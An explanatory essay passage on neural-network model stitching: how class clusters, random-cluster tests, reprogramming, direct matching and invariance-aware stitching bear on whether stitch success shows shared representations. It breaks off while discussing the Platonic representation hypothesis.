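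The cluster explanation does not require full neural collapse. At the last stitching point, the hybrid needs only activations that a linear classifier can separate, and any reasonably accurate network produces those for its own task. Neural collapse is the extreme case, in which the receiver's late layers require almost nothing beyond separate clusters.

Clustering also builds up gradually through a network. Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, used each layer's activations to assign every training image to the nearest class centre, then compared these assignments with the network's final predictions. On MNIST and on photographs of house numbers, the two already matched in fairly shallow layers. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of photographs, they matched fully only in the last layers. A sender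 that classifies digits should therefore supply usable clusters much earlier than one that classifies varied photographs.

### Clusters that no network produced

If a stitch needs only clusters, it should work without a sender. Smith and colleagues tested this with artificial activations, using no images and no cue that a network could have learned. For each class, they drew a random centre with one number between 0 and 1 for every activation at the cut. They then made 6,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples per class by adding random noise to the centre and clipping the results to between 0 and 1. The stitch learned to turn these points into input for a frozen receiver.

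With ten clusters, the artificial activations were fully stitch-compatible with a ResNet-18 trained on coloured digits. The harder test used a thousand clusters and an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, which classifies 76.13% of photographs correctly.

| Cut before | Accuracy on random clusters |
|---|---|
| Block 1 | 4.77% |
| Block 2 | 4.11% |
| Block 3 | 96.59% |
| Block 4 | 100% |
| Block 5 | 100% |
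| Linear classifier | 100% |

As in the birdsong experiment, we learn almost nothing about the receiver from success at the last cut. The result at the third block is much stronger evidence, because the random points then pass through a large part of a frozen photograph classifier. The hybrid still gives the arbitrarily assigned answer, one of a thousand possible, more than 96% of the time. With a second set of ImageNet weights, it reached 99.8% at the same cut after only three passes through the data.

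Smith and colleagues also tried ten, five and two clusters with the ImageNet receiver. The task was easier with fewer clusters, and with two clusters, the hybrid reached 100% accuracy within one pass.

They then widened the clusters, which earlier had a radius of 0.1, by increasing the noise and keeping the centres fixed. They cut two ResNet-18 networks before the third block.

| Receiver | Alone, on its own task | Clusters of radius 0.5 | Radius 0.9 | Radius 0.99 | Radius 1.0 |
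|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98% | 99.7% | 97.3% | 96.4% | 96.0% |
| Colour-Only | 100% | 99.8% | 97.8% | 96.3% | 96.6% |

Accuracy falls as the clusters widen, which is what the explanation predicts. The MNIST receiver passes the usual test at a radius of 0.5 and fails it at 0.9. An experimenter could therefore produce a positive, zero or negative stitching penalty just by adjusting the noise, even though there is no second network for the receiver to resemble.

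Smith and colleagues attribute the fall to the clusters becoming less separable, but a linear classifier that used all the activations at this cut would probably still make almost no mistakes at a radius of 1.0. A standard ResNet-18 has 4 × 4 × 128 = 2,048 activations there. Two random centres in that many dimensions are about 18 apart, so the boundary halfway between them is about 9 from each. If the radius is the standard deviation of the noise in each activation, as their pseudocode suggests, a radius of 1.0 moves a point by only about 1 along the line between two centres.

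The stitch, however, works on one position at a time. Each position has only 128 activations. Within a position, the cluster centres are about 4.6 apart, and clusters with a radius of 1.0 overlap slightly. The fall is therefore better evidence that stitching depends on how well the classes separate within each position than that it depends on how well they separate overall.

### Shifting the labels

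Random clusters are artificial, so a test with real activations is useful. The self-stitch with shifted labels is one such test, in which the hybrid is counted as correct on a picture of a 7 only if it outputs "8".

Smith and colleagues ran this experiment on networks trained on grey digits, colour patches, and digits whose background colour matched their class. In the later layers, the stitches generally reached the baseline. Training the same network's stitch with other label shifts also worked. For one digit network, they tried all ten shifts and got similar curves for each except zero, which leaves the true labels unchanged.

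The network has to represent a 7 and an 8 differently to distinguish them. In the late layers, the digits' clusters are evidently separate enough for the stitch to rearrange them.

In the early layers, the grey-digit network always lost some accuracy. The sender's activations must have contained enough information, because the receiver can classify the digits from them when the labels are true. A more likely reason is that early activations still represent strokes at particular places. To make a 7 look like an 8, the stitch would have to move or add strokes, which a 1×1 convolution can't do. The colour-patch network sometimes had perfect accuracy even before the first block, where the stitch only has to change one colour into another to change the class. Smith and colleagues suggest that the digit classes vary in how well they cluster at early layers. They didn't test this, but it is compatible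 with the explanation above.

### Frozen networks in other jobs

Researchers have also reused frozen networks for unrelated tasks without stitching. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) kept an entire ImageNet classifier frozen and changed only its input. They placed each small image, such as a handwritten digit, in the middle of a large frame of coloured pixels, and trained a single frame to use with every image. They paired the new classes with the first ten ImageNet labels, so in one task "ostrich" meant the picture contained ten squares.

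| Task | Lowest accuracy among six networks | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Counting squares | 97.6% | 99.99% |
| Handwritten digits | 95.0% | 97.5% |
| Handwritten digits with shuffled pixels | 96.8% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 58.6% | 69.1% |
| Handwritten digits, untrained networks | 10.3% | 93.3% |

The shuffled digits are probably the best evidence. Shuffling the pixels removes the edges and shapes that photographs and digits share, but it barely changed accuracy. Elsayed and colleagues conclude that similarity between the two kinds of image doesn't explain the result.

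A frame is also weaker than a stitch, because it can't transform the image it surrounds. In a linear model, it would only add a constant to each score, which could favour one answer for all images but couldn't change how the scores differ between images. The frozen network's nonlinear layers must therefore separate the new classes, with the frame affecting how those layers respond.

Five of the six untrained networks scored only 10% to 45% on the digits, so the receiver's training helps even when it was for an unrelated task. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the random weights may simply have been badly scaled. As of 2022, when and why reprogramming works was still largely unknown, according to *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*.

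*On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming* (Ye, Chen and Liu, 2026) describes the problem in terms close to the cluster explanation. It studies a frozen classifier with a trainable map before it and a trainable relabelling of its answers after it. The paper proves that, with unlimited data, the best such system can fall short of the best possible classifier for only two reasons. Either the frozen network gives the same answer to inputs from different new classes, or the permitted relabellings don't include the one needed. The theory doesn't separately require the old and new tasks to resemble each other, though a resemblance may make a suitable input map easier to find.

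Their experiment shows how much this depends on the freedom of the map. They froze two networks that read upright digits and used them to decide whether digits turned by 90 degrees were odd or even. When the system could rotate the image and freely relabel the ten answers, its error was 1.0% with one network and 0.6% with the other. Without the rotation, the error was 39.8% and 35.4%, even with 3,200 training examples. With untrained networks, the full system did little or no better than guessing. A choice among four rotations allows far less freedom than an affine stitch at a late layer. It can't create new clusters, so success here did depend on what the receiver had learned.

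Language models can also serve as frozen receivers for other kinds of data. In *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) froze the layers that do most of the computation in GPT-2, a model trained on text. They trained a new input layer, a new output layer, the position codes and the small scaling steps inside the network, which together make up less than 0.1% of the weights. The resulting network classified handwritten digits with 98.0% accuracy, compared with 91.7% for the same network with random frozen weights. This suggested that pretraining on text was useful for classifying images.

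Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) showed in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* that much of this gap came from the training settings. Lu and colleagues had used one learning rate (the size of each training step) for nearly every task, while Rothermel and colleagues tuned it separately for each case. ListOps, in the table below, is a set of nested calculations on lists of digits.

| Network | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, one grey pixel at a time |
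|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, frozen | 38.9% | 98.0% | 61.8% | 44.2% |
| Trained on text, frozen | 46.1% | 98.5% | 66.3% | 54.7% |
| Random weights, then fully trained | 57.6% | 98.7% | 77.8% | 62.0% |

On MNIST, networks trained on text score only half a point higher than networks with random weights. The gap grows to as much as about ten points on the harder tasks, but there the frozen networks fall well behind fully trained ones. The trainable parts are also spread through the whole network, so they have more influence than a single stitch.

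These experiments partly support the cluster explanation, because they show that a frozen network can give correct answers for a task it was never trained on, using arbitrarily assigned labels. The receiver also seems to do more than provide targets, since its layers can help separate the new classes, and training usually makes them better at it.

### Small and large networks

The cluster explanation works best for late layers. It doesn't fully explain why small networks can often be stitched at every layer while stitching large ones fails at early layers.

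Part of the difference comes from the sender. Digits and colours separate in early layers, while varied photographs separate in late ones, so an early cut in an ImageNet sender may not provide usable clusters. But the sender can't explain why random clusters scored below 5% at the first two cuts of the ImageNet receiver, because those clusters are well separated by construction at every cut. The obstacle there must be in the stitch, its training or the receiver.

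Grid size is one possible explanation. A standard ResNet-50 has 56 × 56 = 3,136 positions at its first two cuts, compared with 49 in the small network, and each random centre has an unrelated vector at every position. Results with VGG19 are consistent with this explanation. VGG19 has a 32 × 32 grid at an early cut where ResNet-18 has a 7 × 7 one, and stitching random clusters there to VGG19 networks trained on colour gave very uneven results. Smith and colleagues tried several new starting points for the stitch with the worst of these networks, and accuracy varied between 40% and 80%. They mention the larger grid and VGG19's lack of skip connections as possible causes.

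Grid size is only part of the explanation. Between the second and third cuts of the ImageNet receiver, the number of positions falls to 784, the number of channels doubles, and accuracy jumps from 4% to 97%, even though the stitch is still far too restricted to place the centres of a thousand classes exactly.

The ImageNet receiver also has a thousand classes, compared with ten for the small networks. The stitches may also have needed different training. The reprogramming results show that a large frozen classifier can handle a simple task it wasn't trained for, starting from its first layer, but Elsayed and colleagues trained each digit frame for at least 60,000 steps, about thirty times as many as the birdsong stitches.

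Tests with random clusters should be able to separate these causes. An experimenter could join ten clusters instead of a thousand at the first cut of the ImageNet receiver, then repeat the test with cluster centres that each have one random vector copied to every position. If using fewer clusters were enough to make the stitch work, the number of classes would be the main obstacle. If only copying the vector worked, the problem would be the spatial pattern, which a 1×1 convolution can't rearrange.

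## Can a stricter stitching test tell such networks apart?

Hard label matching accepts any activations that make the receiver give the right answer, including ones that the receiver's own early layers would never produce. One way to make the test stricter is direct matching, which requires activations like those the early layers do produce. Balogh and Jelasity recommend it because stitches trained on labels failed some very basic checks. But direct matching can also mislead when two cues always occur together, so Athanasiadis and colleagues also changed the images used to train the stitch.

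### Activations the receiver never normally gets

Any similarity measure should rate a layer as most similar to itself. Balogh and Jelasity checked this on ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers (ViT-Tiny), all trained on CIFAR-10. They stitched every layer of each network to every layer of the same network and noted which pairing scored highest. They repeated this between networks with different starting weights, where the best match should be the layer at the same depth. The table shows how often each method picked the expected layer.

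| Method | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, ViT-Tiny | Two networks, ResNet-18 | Two networks, ViT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Hard label matching, by accuracy | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, by remaining distance | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |

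The failures in the first two columns are odd because every stitch started from the direct matching solution. For a layer stitched to itself, that solution leaves the activations unchanged, so training on labels must have moved the stitch away from a perfect match.

Ties probably explain part of this, because many of the hybrids were about as accurate as the unstitched network and small random differences could decide which layer came first. But a measure that scores distant layers as high as identical ones is not much use for comparing layers. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) had already found in *Model Stitching* that a sender's layer stitches well into all the receiver's layers at earlier relative depths. Class clusters would explain this, since a late layer has already separated the classes and the receiver can classify from an earlier layer as long as they are separate.

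Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the stitches were sending the receiver abnormal activations. To check, they trained a separate detector network for each layer of interest. The detector first learned to classify the receiver's normal activations at that layer into the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They then fine-tuned it to separate these activations from those produced by a collection of 300,000 unrelated images, using a quantity called energy. If the detector's ten class scores are z₁, …, z₁₀, then

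energy = −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀))

The energy is low when at least one class score is high, which is expected for normal activations. For each pair of layers, they compared the energies of the stitched activations with those of the receiver's own. They summarised the comparison as the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen stitched activation has a higher energy than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 0.5 means the detector can't distinguish the two kinds of activation, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

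With hard label matching, many of the values were close to 1, even for hybrids with excellent accuracy. The main exceptions were early layers stitched to themselves or to the corresponding layer of another network. With direct matching, only hybrids with low accuracy had abnormal activations.

The detector is a full-sized network, so it may pick up differences that don't change the output of the receiver's late layers. A value near 1 therefore doesn't measure how much the abnormality affects the receiver. It does show that even an affine stitch can produce an accurate hybrid without translating the sender's activations into the receiver's usual ones.

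Direct matching also did well in a test of whether similarity scores track how useful activations are for classification. Balogh and Jelasity compressed a layer's activations into fewer and fewer dimensions and measured how much accuracy a linear classifier lost. Across six combinations of dataset and architecture, the rank correlation between this accuracy loss and the drop in direct matching's score was between 0.86 and 0.92, compared with 0.63 to 0.90 for CKA. They still think training a stitch on labels can provide evidence that two layers are dissimilar. If the stitch fails even though this training allows abnormal activations, the layers are probably incompatible, unless training missed a good stitch.

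### A planted pixel

Direct matching solves the problem of shifted labels because it doesn't use labels, but the problem of the coloured digits remains, where two networks use different cues that always occur together.

Athanasiadis and colleagues showed this with CIFAR-10 photographs to which they had added a pixel whose colour depended on the class. A network trained on these photographs relied almost completely on the pixel and did only slightly better than chance on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. They used this network as the sender and a network trained on ordinary photographs as the receiver. The receiver did about equally well with and without the added pixels.

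They trained and tested the stitch on photographs with pixels, so both networks had the cue they needed. In the deep layers, the hybrid's predictions agreed closely with the receiver's, whether the stitch was trained with hard label matching, soft label matching or direct matching. On some other architectures, direct matching gave low agreement at many layers, but agreement recovered by the last one.

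Direct matching isn't strict enough here because both networks cluster their late activations by class. The receiver's late layers produce similar activations for all photographs of cats, and the sender's do the same for all photographs with the cat pixel. An affine map from the sender's cluster to the receiver's gives both a small distance and the right answer. The receiver then gets normal activations for a cat, even though the sender has only recognised a pixel.

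Athanasiadis and colleagues also tried an objective of their own, functional latent alignment. Direct matching penalises every difference at the cut, including differences that the later layers would ignore, while soft label matching checks only the final output. Functional latent alignment compares the hybrid with the receiver at a series of layers, from the cut to the last one before the classifier:

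minimise over s: mean over x and l of ‖F≤l(x) − B≤l(x)‖ / ‖B≤l(x)‖

F≤l(x) is the hybrid's activations at layer l. Dividing by the size of the receiver's activations stops layers with large activations from dominating the objective. This objective also gave high agreement for the sender that relied on the pixel. Matching the receiver more thoroughly doesn't help tell the networks apart as long as the pixel and the animal appear in the same photographs.

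### Breaking the link between two cues

Haydn Jones gives an example in a blog post, *a better index of similarity*. One network detects cats by their ears and another by their tails. Almost every photograph that shows one of these features also shows the other, so the two detectors look alike. An image of a toucan with a cat's tail would tell them apart.

The same thing happens in a toy case with numbers. Each input is a pair (x₁, x₂). The sender's activation is x₁, the receiver's is x₂, and the receiver answers "cat" if its activation is positive and "dog" if it is negative. In the data, cats are always (1, 1) and dogs are always (−1, −1), in equal numbers. Direct matching looks for the stitch wx₁ + b that minimises

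mean of (wx₁ + b − x₂)²

With w = 1 and b = 0, the error is zero. The hybrid matches the receiver on every input, although the networks read different numbers.

If each input keeps its x₁ but gets a random x₂, the sender's activation doesn't change. There are now four equally common training inputs: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). When x₁ is 1, the target x₂ is 1 half the time and −1 the other half, so the output with the smallest squared error is their average, 0. The same is true when x₁ is −1. The best stitch therefore has w = 0 and b = 0, and it outputs 0 for every input. On the original data, the hybrid's output is always exactly on the boundary between "cat" and "dog", so it gives no information about which is correct.

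The score can also fall partway. Suppose the receiver's activation is the average of x₁ and x₂, so that the networks share one cue but not the other. On the original data, the best stitch is again w = 1. When x₂ is random and x₁ is 1, the target averages (1 + 0)/2, so the best stitch is w = 1/2. The hybrid's output has the right sign but is only half as far from the boundary as the receiver's own activation.

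If the sender's activations contain both numbers, however, nothing is left to vary, so the new inputs are the same as the old ones and the test is no stricter than ordinary direct matching.

### How invariance-aware stitching works

For a real network, nobody knows in advance which changes to an image the sender will fail to register. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, used an optimisation method to find such changes and named the resulting images identically represented inputs. Athanasiadis and colleagues turned the idea into a stitching test:

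1. Take a training image x and record the sender's activations at the cut, A≤l(x).
2. Make a new image x′ of uniform random noise.
3. Keep the sender frozen and adjust the pixels of x′ by gradient descent for 200 steps, so as to reduce ‖A≤l(x′) − A≤l(x)‖ / ‖A≤l(x)‖.
4. Do the same for every training image.
5. Train the stitch on the generated images, using the receiver's own response to x′ as the target.
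6. Test the hybrid on ordinary images.

The stitch gets almost the same activations from x′ as from x. If the receiver also responds to both images the same way, training on the generated images should produce the same stitch as training on the originals. If the receiver responds differently, the stitch learns to reproduce responses that have little to do with the original images, and the hybrid should fail on ordinary images.

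With the coloured digits, an experimenter who knew about the colour shortcut could make inputs by hand that the network represents identically, by keeping the background and drawing a different digit on it. Gradient descent finds suitable changes without anyone identifying the cue.

If a colour network's activations at the cut still encode the digit's shape, though, x′ has to reproduce that shape too, and the stitch may succeed. This matters most at shallow cuts, where the activations retain nearly everything about the image and x′ ends up close to x. The test therefore adds little in early layers and most in late ones, where class clusters make ordinary stitching easy.

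### The pixel sender fails

Athanasiadis and colleagues scored the hybrids by how well they reproduced the receiver's predictions rather than by accuracy. For each test image, they computed

agreement = B(x)·F(x) / max(B(x)·B(x), F(x)·F(x))

B(x) and F(x) are the lists of ten class probabilities from the receiver and the hybrid, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Identical predictions score 1, however uncertain they are. If the receiver is certain of one class and the hybrid spreads its probability evenly over all ten, the score is 0.1. A hybrid can't score highly by being right where the receiver is wrong, so the kind of improvement from extra training that self-stitches reveal doesn't count in its favour.

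They stitched four senders into one receiver, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, at nine depths. The senders were the receiver itself, a network trained from different starting weights, a SimCLR network trained without labels except for its final classifier, and the network that relied on the pixel. They started every stitch from an ordinary direct matching solution, so a bad starting point can't explain a low score.

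Ordinary stitching gave high agreement for all four in the deep layers. With invariance-aware stitching, agreement fell faster with depth the more the sender's training differed from the receiver's, and it soon dropped to chance for the sender that relied on the pixel. This held for soft label matching, direct matching and functional latent alignment, although direct matching gave lower agreement throughout.

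The pixel result is the most convincing because this sender performs nearly at chance without the pixel, so we know independently that it doesn't recognise the animals. The ranking of the other three fits the researchers' expectations, but nobody has an independent measure of how different a SimCLR network is from a supervised one.

Athanasiadis and colleagues also trained stitches on the generated images with hard label matching, giving each image the label of its original. These stitches did about as well as stitches trained on ordinary photographs, even for the sender that relied on the pixel, so the generated images still gave the sender enough information about the classes. Hard label matching passes because its target is a fixed label, which doesn't depend on the receiver's own response to x′. For the same reason, training on generated images can't make hard label matching a stricter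 test.

Another check paired a network with itself, passing the original photograph through one copy and the generated version through the other. Direct matching was almost perfect on CIFAR-10, so the generated images produced nearly the same activations as the originals.

Soft label matching was less reliable on larger images. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in a hundred classes, it failed to join a large vision transformer (ViT-Base) to itself, even though leaving the activations unchanged would have been a perfect solution. Athanasiadis and colleagues count this as a failed check. A low score on that network could therefore result from a poorly trained stitch, as with the shallow cuts in the satellite-image experiments.

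### Cues that neither network had seen

A stitch can also learn to use a cue that is new to both networks. To measure this, Athanasiadis and colleagues paired the same CIFAR-10 receiver with a fifth sender, trained on ten ImageNet classes at low resolution. Neither network had seen the coloured pixels, and only the stitch could learn to use them. They trained the stitch on one of three versions of CIFAR-10. In the first, each class had its own pixel colour and fixed pixel position. In the second, only the colour indicated the class. In the third, the control, random noise replaced the pixel patterns.

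They then tested each hybrid on two sets of images, one with the pixels as in training and one with them swapped between classes, so that a cat image might have the pixel that used to mark dogs. The difference in agreement between the two sets shows how much the hybrid depends on the pixels, and is zero if the hybrid ignores them.

With ordinary stitching, all four objectives produced hybrids that used the pixels, most of all when the position was fixed. With invariance-aware stitching, this dependence fell sharply, often to near zero, for every objective except hard label matching. In ordinary photographs, the pixel predicts the receiver's answer because the receiver recognises the animal next to it. In a generated image, the sender's activations may still contain a trace of the pixel, but that trace helps the stitch only if the receiver still recognises the animal.

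A difference near zero means little by itself, because a hybrid that gives the same answer to every input also ignores the pixels. The objectives have to balance avoiding the unseen pixels with agreeing with the receiver. On transformers, soft label matching usually produced the highest agreement, but its hybrids also used the unseen pixels more. Direct matching avoided them best on ViT-Tiny, though it generally gave lower agreement. On every other architecture, functional latent alignment avoided the pixels about as well as direct matching and produced higher agreement. Athanasiadis and colleagues don't say which objective is best, and an experimenter comparing two scores would have to use the same objective for both.

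### What a low score means

Two networks can fail the stricter test while using the same cues, because networks trained in the ordinary way tend to ignore different things even when they differ only in their starting weights.

Nanda and colleagues measured this without stitching. They generated inputs that one network represents the same way as the originals, showed both sets to a second network, and used CKA to compare its activations on the two sets. A score near 1 means that the second network also represents the two sets alike. The table gives results for pairs of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights, compared at the layer before the classifier. Adversarial training means training on images altered slightly to make the network err.

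| Measure | Two ordinary networks | Two adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| CKA between the networks, ordinary images | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Shared invariance, each direction | 0.61 and 0.56 | 0.93 and 0.94 |
| Same prediction on generated images, each direction | 52% and 35% | 89% and 90% |
| Shared invariance, worst-case images | 0.09 and 0.06 | 0.10 and 0.08 |

The two ordinary networks are almost identical by CKA on ordinary images, but the second network's prediction often changes between images that the first represents the same way. Nanda and colleagues found a similar pattern with one network trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on CIFAR-100. These networks shared more invariances in their early layers than in their late ones, and adversarial training raised the scores at every layer despite the different datasets.

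In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) generated inputs from noise to match the activations of ten image networks and two speech networks. Inputs matched at late layers often looked like noise to people, who could barely identify them above chance. Other networks also tended to fail on the inputs that people could not identify. The researchers concluded that each network has invariances of its own, beyond those that its task requires.

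Some of the agreement lost under invariance-aware stitching may come from how the two networks respond to strange, noisy images that neither will receive in use. Athanasiadis and colleagues found that pairs of adversarially trained networks scored higher than all other combinations. Ordinary stitching had missed much of this difference. Using hard label matching, Balogh and Jelasity (2023) had found in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations* that ordinary and adversarially trained networks were compatible in accuracy at every layer.

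Inputs unlike the training data are exactly what matters to someone worried about shortcuts, so one could argue that ordinary networks really do differ in this way and that the test should count the difference. But the score doesn't separate shortcuts that might show up in a hospital or on a road from noise patterns that only gradient descent would find.

A high score on generated images does not guarantee that two networks behave alike in normal use. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) compared ImageNet networks with increasing amounts of adversarial training. With more of this training, the networks' predictions grew more alike on generated images and less alike on ordinary photographs. Most of the disagreement on ordinary photographs seemed to come from the final classifiers, because retraining only those made the predictions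 agree more.

The result also depends on which generated images are used. For any photograph, endless images are indistinguishable to the sender from the original, and the method trains on only one of them. When Nanda and colleagues deliberately searched for images that the second network would treat differently, even the adversarially trained pair scored about 0.1 (last row of the table above). In a related comparison between networks and people, *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) found that the way of generating the images could reverse the conclusion. The paper recommends starting from noise without constraining how the image looks, as invariance-aware stitching does. A version that searched only among realistic images might be more useful for detecting shortcuts, since it would leave out most of the invariances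 to noise.

Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed true similarity to check their scores against. Testing more pairs of networks with known cues would help. The coloured-digit networks would suit this because the experimenter decides what each one can learn, and testing many such pairs could show how low a score has to be before it indicates a different cue.

### When the networks take different inputs

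Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers and left other tasks and modalities for future work. The method is hard to extend to networks that take different kinds of input, because in step 5 the receiver has to respond to the generated input x′ on its own. A language model that reads only text can't respond to an image. An experimenter could generate images that a frozen image encoder represents identically, but the language model couldn't provide a target for them.

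Captions don't solve this. A person could describe the original photograph, but the generated version may look like noise. Reusing the original caption would amount to hard label matching, so the stitch would succeed for the same reason as in the hard-label check. A second network could caption the generated images, but the experiment would then also test that network's invariances.

In the birdsong experiment, both networks take pictures as input, so the method could be used. But the stitch would have to reproduce the birdsong network's arbitrary responses to photographs, and the experimenter could no longer choose which bird to pair with each kind of photograph. We would expect a low score, so only a high one would tell us much. The same is true of a digit-reading network given colour patches.

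The world models for planning are more promising because their encoders all take the same camera images as input. If we count each encoder as part of its network, an experimenter could generate camera images that one network represents identically and feed them to the other, while keeping the actions fixed.

### Stitching in both directions

Another way to make the test stricter is to require good stitching in both directions, as Almudévar and Ortega do. Their argument uses the idea of usable information, meaning information that a limited set of predictors can extract. A linear classifier, for instance, can't use information that only a nonlinear network could decode. For a fixed receiver and a permitted family of stitches, they show that

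usable information in B beyond A = max(0, loss of the best stitched network − loss of the receiver)

The loss is cross-entropy, so this is essentially the stitching penalty in different units, with negative values set to zero. Even when the value is zero, A's activations may contain much more information than B's.

For example, in two neighbouring layers of one network, the later layer is a function of the earlier one, so a stitch from the earlier to the later layer always exists if the permitted family includes that function. The reverse stitch may be impossible, because the later layer may have discarded information. Testing only the stitch from earlier to later would make the two layers look equivalent.

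Almudévar and Ortega also make the test stricter by using a finer-grained task. They scored pairs of CIFAR-100 networks on the dataset's hundred classes and again on its twenty broader groups. With very few exceptions, the score was at least as high on the broad groups. The strictest task is to reconstruct the input, and activations that are equivalent for reconstruction are equivalent for every task that depends only on the input.

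Neither of these measures tells the two networks in the toy case apart, though. In the original data, x₁ and x₂ are always equal, so each activation predicts the other perfectly and stitching works in both directions. Either number is also enough to reconstruct the whole input. The networks therefore pass even the strictest version of the test, and only new inputs where x₁ and x₂ differ can tell them apart.

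Invariance-aware stitching still needs to be run in both directions, with each network taking a turn as sender. Suppose one network's activations contain both x₁ and x₂, its late layers use both, and the other network reads only x₂. If the first network is the sender, any input it represents identically to the original is the same as the original, so the stitch is perfect. If the second is the sender, inputs it represents identically can differ in x₁, which the stitch can't supply to the receiver. Athanasiadis and colleagues call their requirement "forward–backward compatibility", but "backward" refers to tracing activations back to the inputs that could have produced them, while the sender and receiver keep their roles.

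The pixel experiment stitches only from the network that relies on the pixel into the ordinary one. Stitching in the other direction could well give a higher score. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network doesn't use the coloured pixel, but its activations may preserve it for several layers, and that would be enough for a receiver that relies only on the pixel.

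## Do these results undercut stitching as evidence of shared representations?

Almost all the stitching results that researchers cite as evidence of convergence come from the ordinary test, so it matters how much a good score on that test is worth. Laid out as premises, the argument is:

1. If two networks have converged on the same representation, a simple stitch can join them.
2. A simple stitch can join these two networks.
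3. Therefore, these two networks have converged on the same representation.

A successful stitch doesn't prove that two networks have converged on shared representations, because networks that haven't converged can also be stitched together. For example, a colour network can be stitched to a digit reader.

The first premise has some theoretical support. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs, gives an upper bound on the error after stitching. Closely aligned networks should therefore stitch well. But because this is only an upper bound, a low error after stitching doesn't imply close alignment.

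An invalid deduction can still be good evidence, just as a positive medical test makes an illness more likely without proving it. By Bayes' rule,

odds of convergence after a success = odds before × P(success if converged) / P(success if not converged)

Nobody has measured these probabilities on a representative set of networks. The figures below are invented, and they assume even odds beforehand.

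| Invented case | Success if converged | Success if not converged | Belief in convergence after a success | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late layer | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% | 33% |
| Early layer | 0.95 | 0.05 | 95% | 5% |
| Early layer, training misses 40% of good stitches | 0.57 | 0.03 | 95% | 31% |

At the late layer, a success barely changes the belief that the networks have converged, because a stitch would probably have worked even if they hadn't. At the early layer, a success raises that belief from 50% to 95%. The third row assumes that training misses a good stitch equally often whether or not the networks have converged. A success is then as strong evidence for convergence as before, but a failure is much weaker evidence against it.

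The dispute is mainly about how likely stitching is to succeed when the networks differ, which an experimenter can estimate only by stitching networks known to differ. Bansal and colleagues tested one kind of difference by using an untrained sender as a control. Smith and colleagues tested another kind, where both networks are trained but on different cues or tasks, and the success rate was often much higher.

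### What the earlier studies inferred

Bansal and colleagues conjectured that almost any two networks trained by the same procedure can be stitched together at every layer, and they took this to mean that the networks' representations are equivalent. They made a more modest claim about networks trained in different ways, mainly about the early layers.

Part of their argument for preferring stitching to CKA is circular. They noted that CKA sometimes rates two networks as far apart when "we intuitively believe that they should be close", for instance when the networks differ only in their starting weights. Stitching rates such pairs as close, and they counted this in its favour. But if researchers choose a measure because it finds similarity where they expect it, its results are weak evidence that they were right to expect it.

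Some of their other results could more easily have contradicted their conclusion. Accuracy improved when they stitched layers from a network trained for 160 passes through the data into the same network after 80 passes. Layers from a wide network also improved a narrow one, but not the reverse. As they point out, theory doesn't guarantee that a better network's layers will help a weaker one. The better network might rely on complex features, such as a furry ear, that the weaker one couldn't decode.

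These results suggest that the better layers are compatible with the weaker network, but class clusters would also explain them, since a better network separates the classes more cleanly.

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez and colleagues doubted that stitches translate between networks' representations at all. They had stitched all 256 ordered pairs of sixteen small ResNets, expecting each sender layer to match one or two receiver layers at a similar depth. Instead, each sender layer stitched well into every proportionally earlier receiver layer. They considered two explanations. The networks may keep more detail in their late layers than people usually assume, or, under what they called the hacking hypothesis, the stitch may give the receiver activations unlike its usual ones that happen to produce the right answers.

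To test whether stitches trained on labels were hacking the receiver, they measured how far the stitched activations were from those the receiver's own early layers produce. They used a stitch trained by direct matching as a baseline for how small that distance could be. Hacking should have made the squared error many orders of magnitude larger than this baseline. For layers at the same position in both networks, the average error was about 3 to 320 times larger across four sets of results, which they considered inconclusive. They also stitched intermediate layers back into the first layer, where the stitch outputs an image, but saw only a gradual loss of detail.

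They still defended functional similarity as a meaningful idea, arguing that if two representations can serve similar purposes, then "in some sense they encode similar information". They also argued that a score in units of accuracy is easier to interpret, because researchers understand tasks better than the geometry of activations. The point about units is fair, but the colour patches show that the representations may share very little information.

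### How much of the Platonic hypothesis rests on stitching

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in their position paper, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that networks trained with different data, objectives and modalities are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. This adds to the Anna Karenina scenario the claim that what successful networks have in common reflects the world that produced the data. They give three reasons to expect convergence: fewer representations work for all tasks as the number of tasks grows, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions.

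They also describe an idealised world in which networks would converge exactly. Each event in it has one image and one description. A network sees only images, or only descriptions, and learns to tell pairs that occur close together in time from pairs that don't. Under suitable conditions, the inner product of its vectors for two observations a and b becomes

f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

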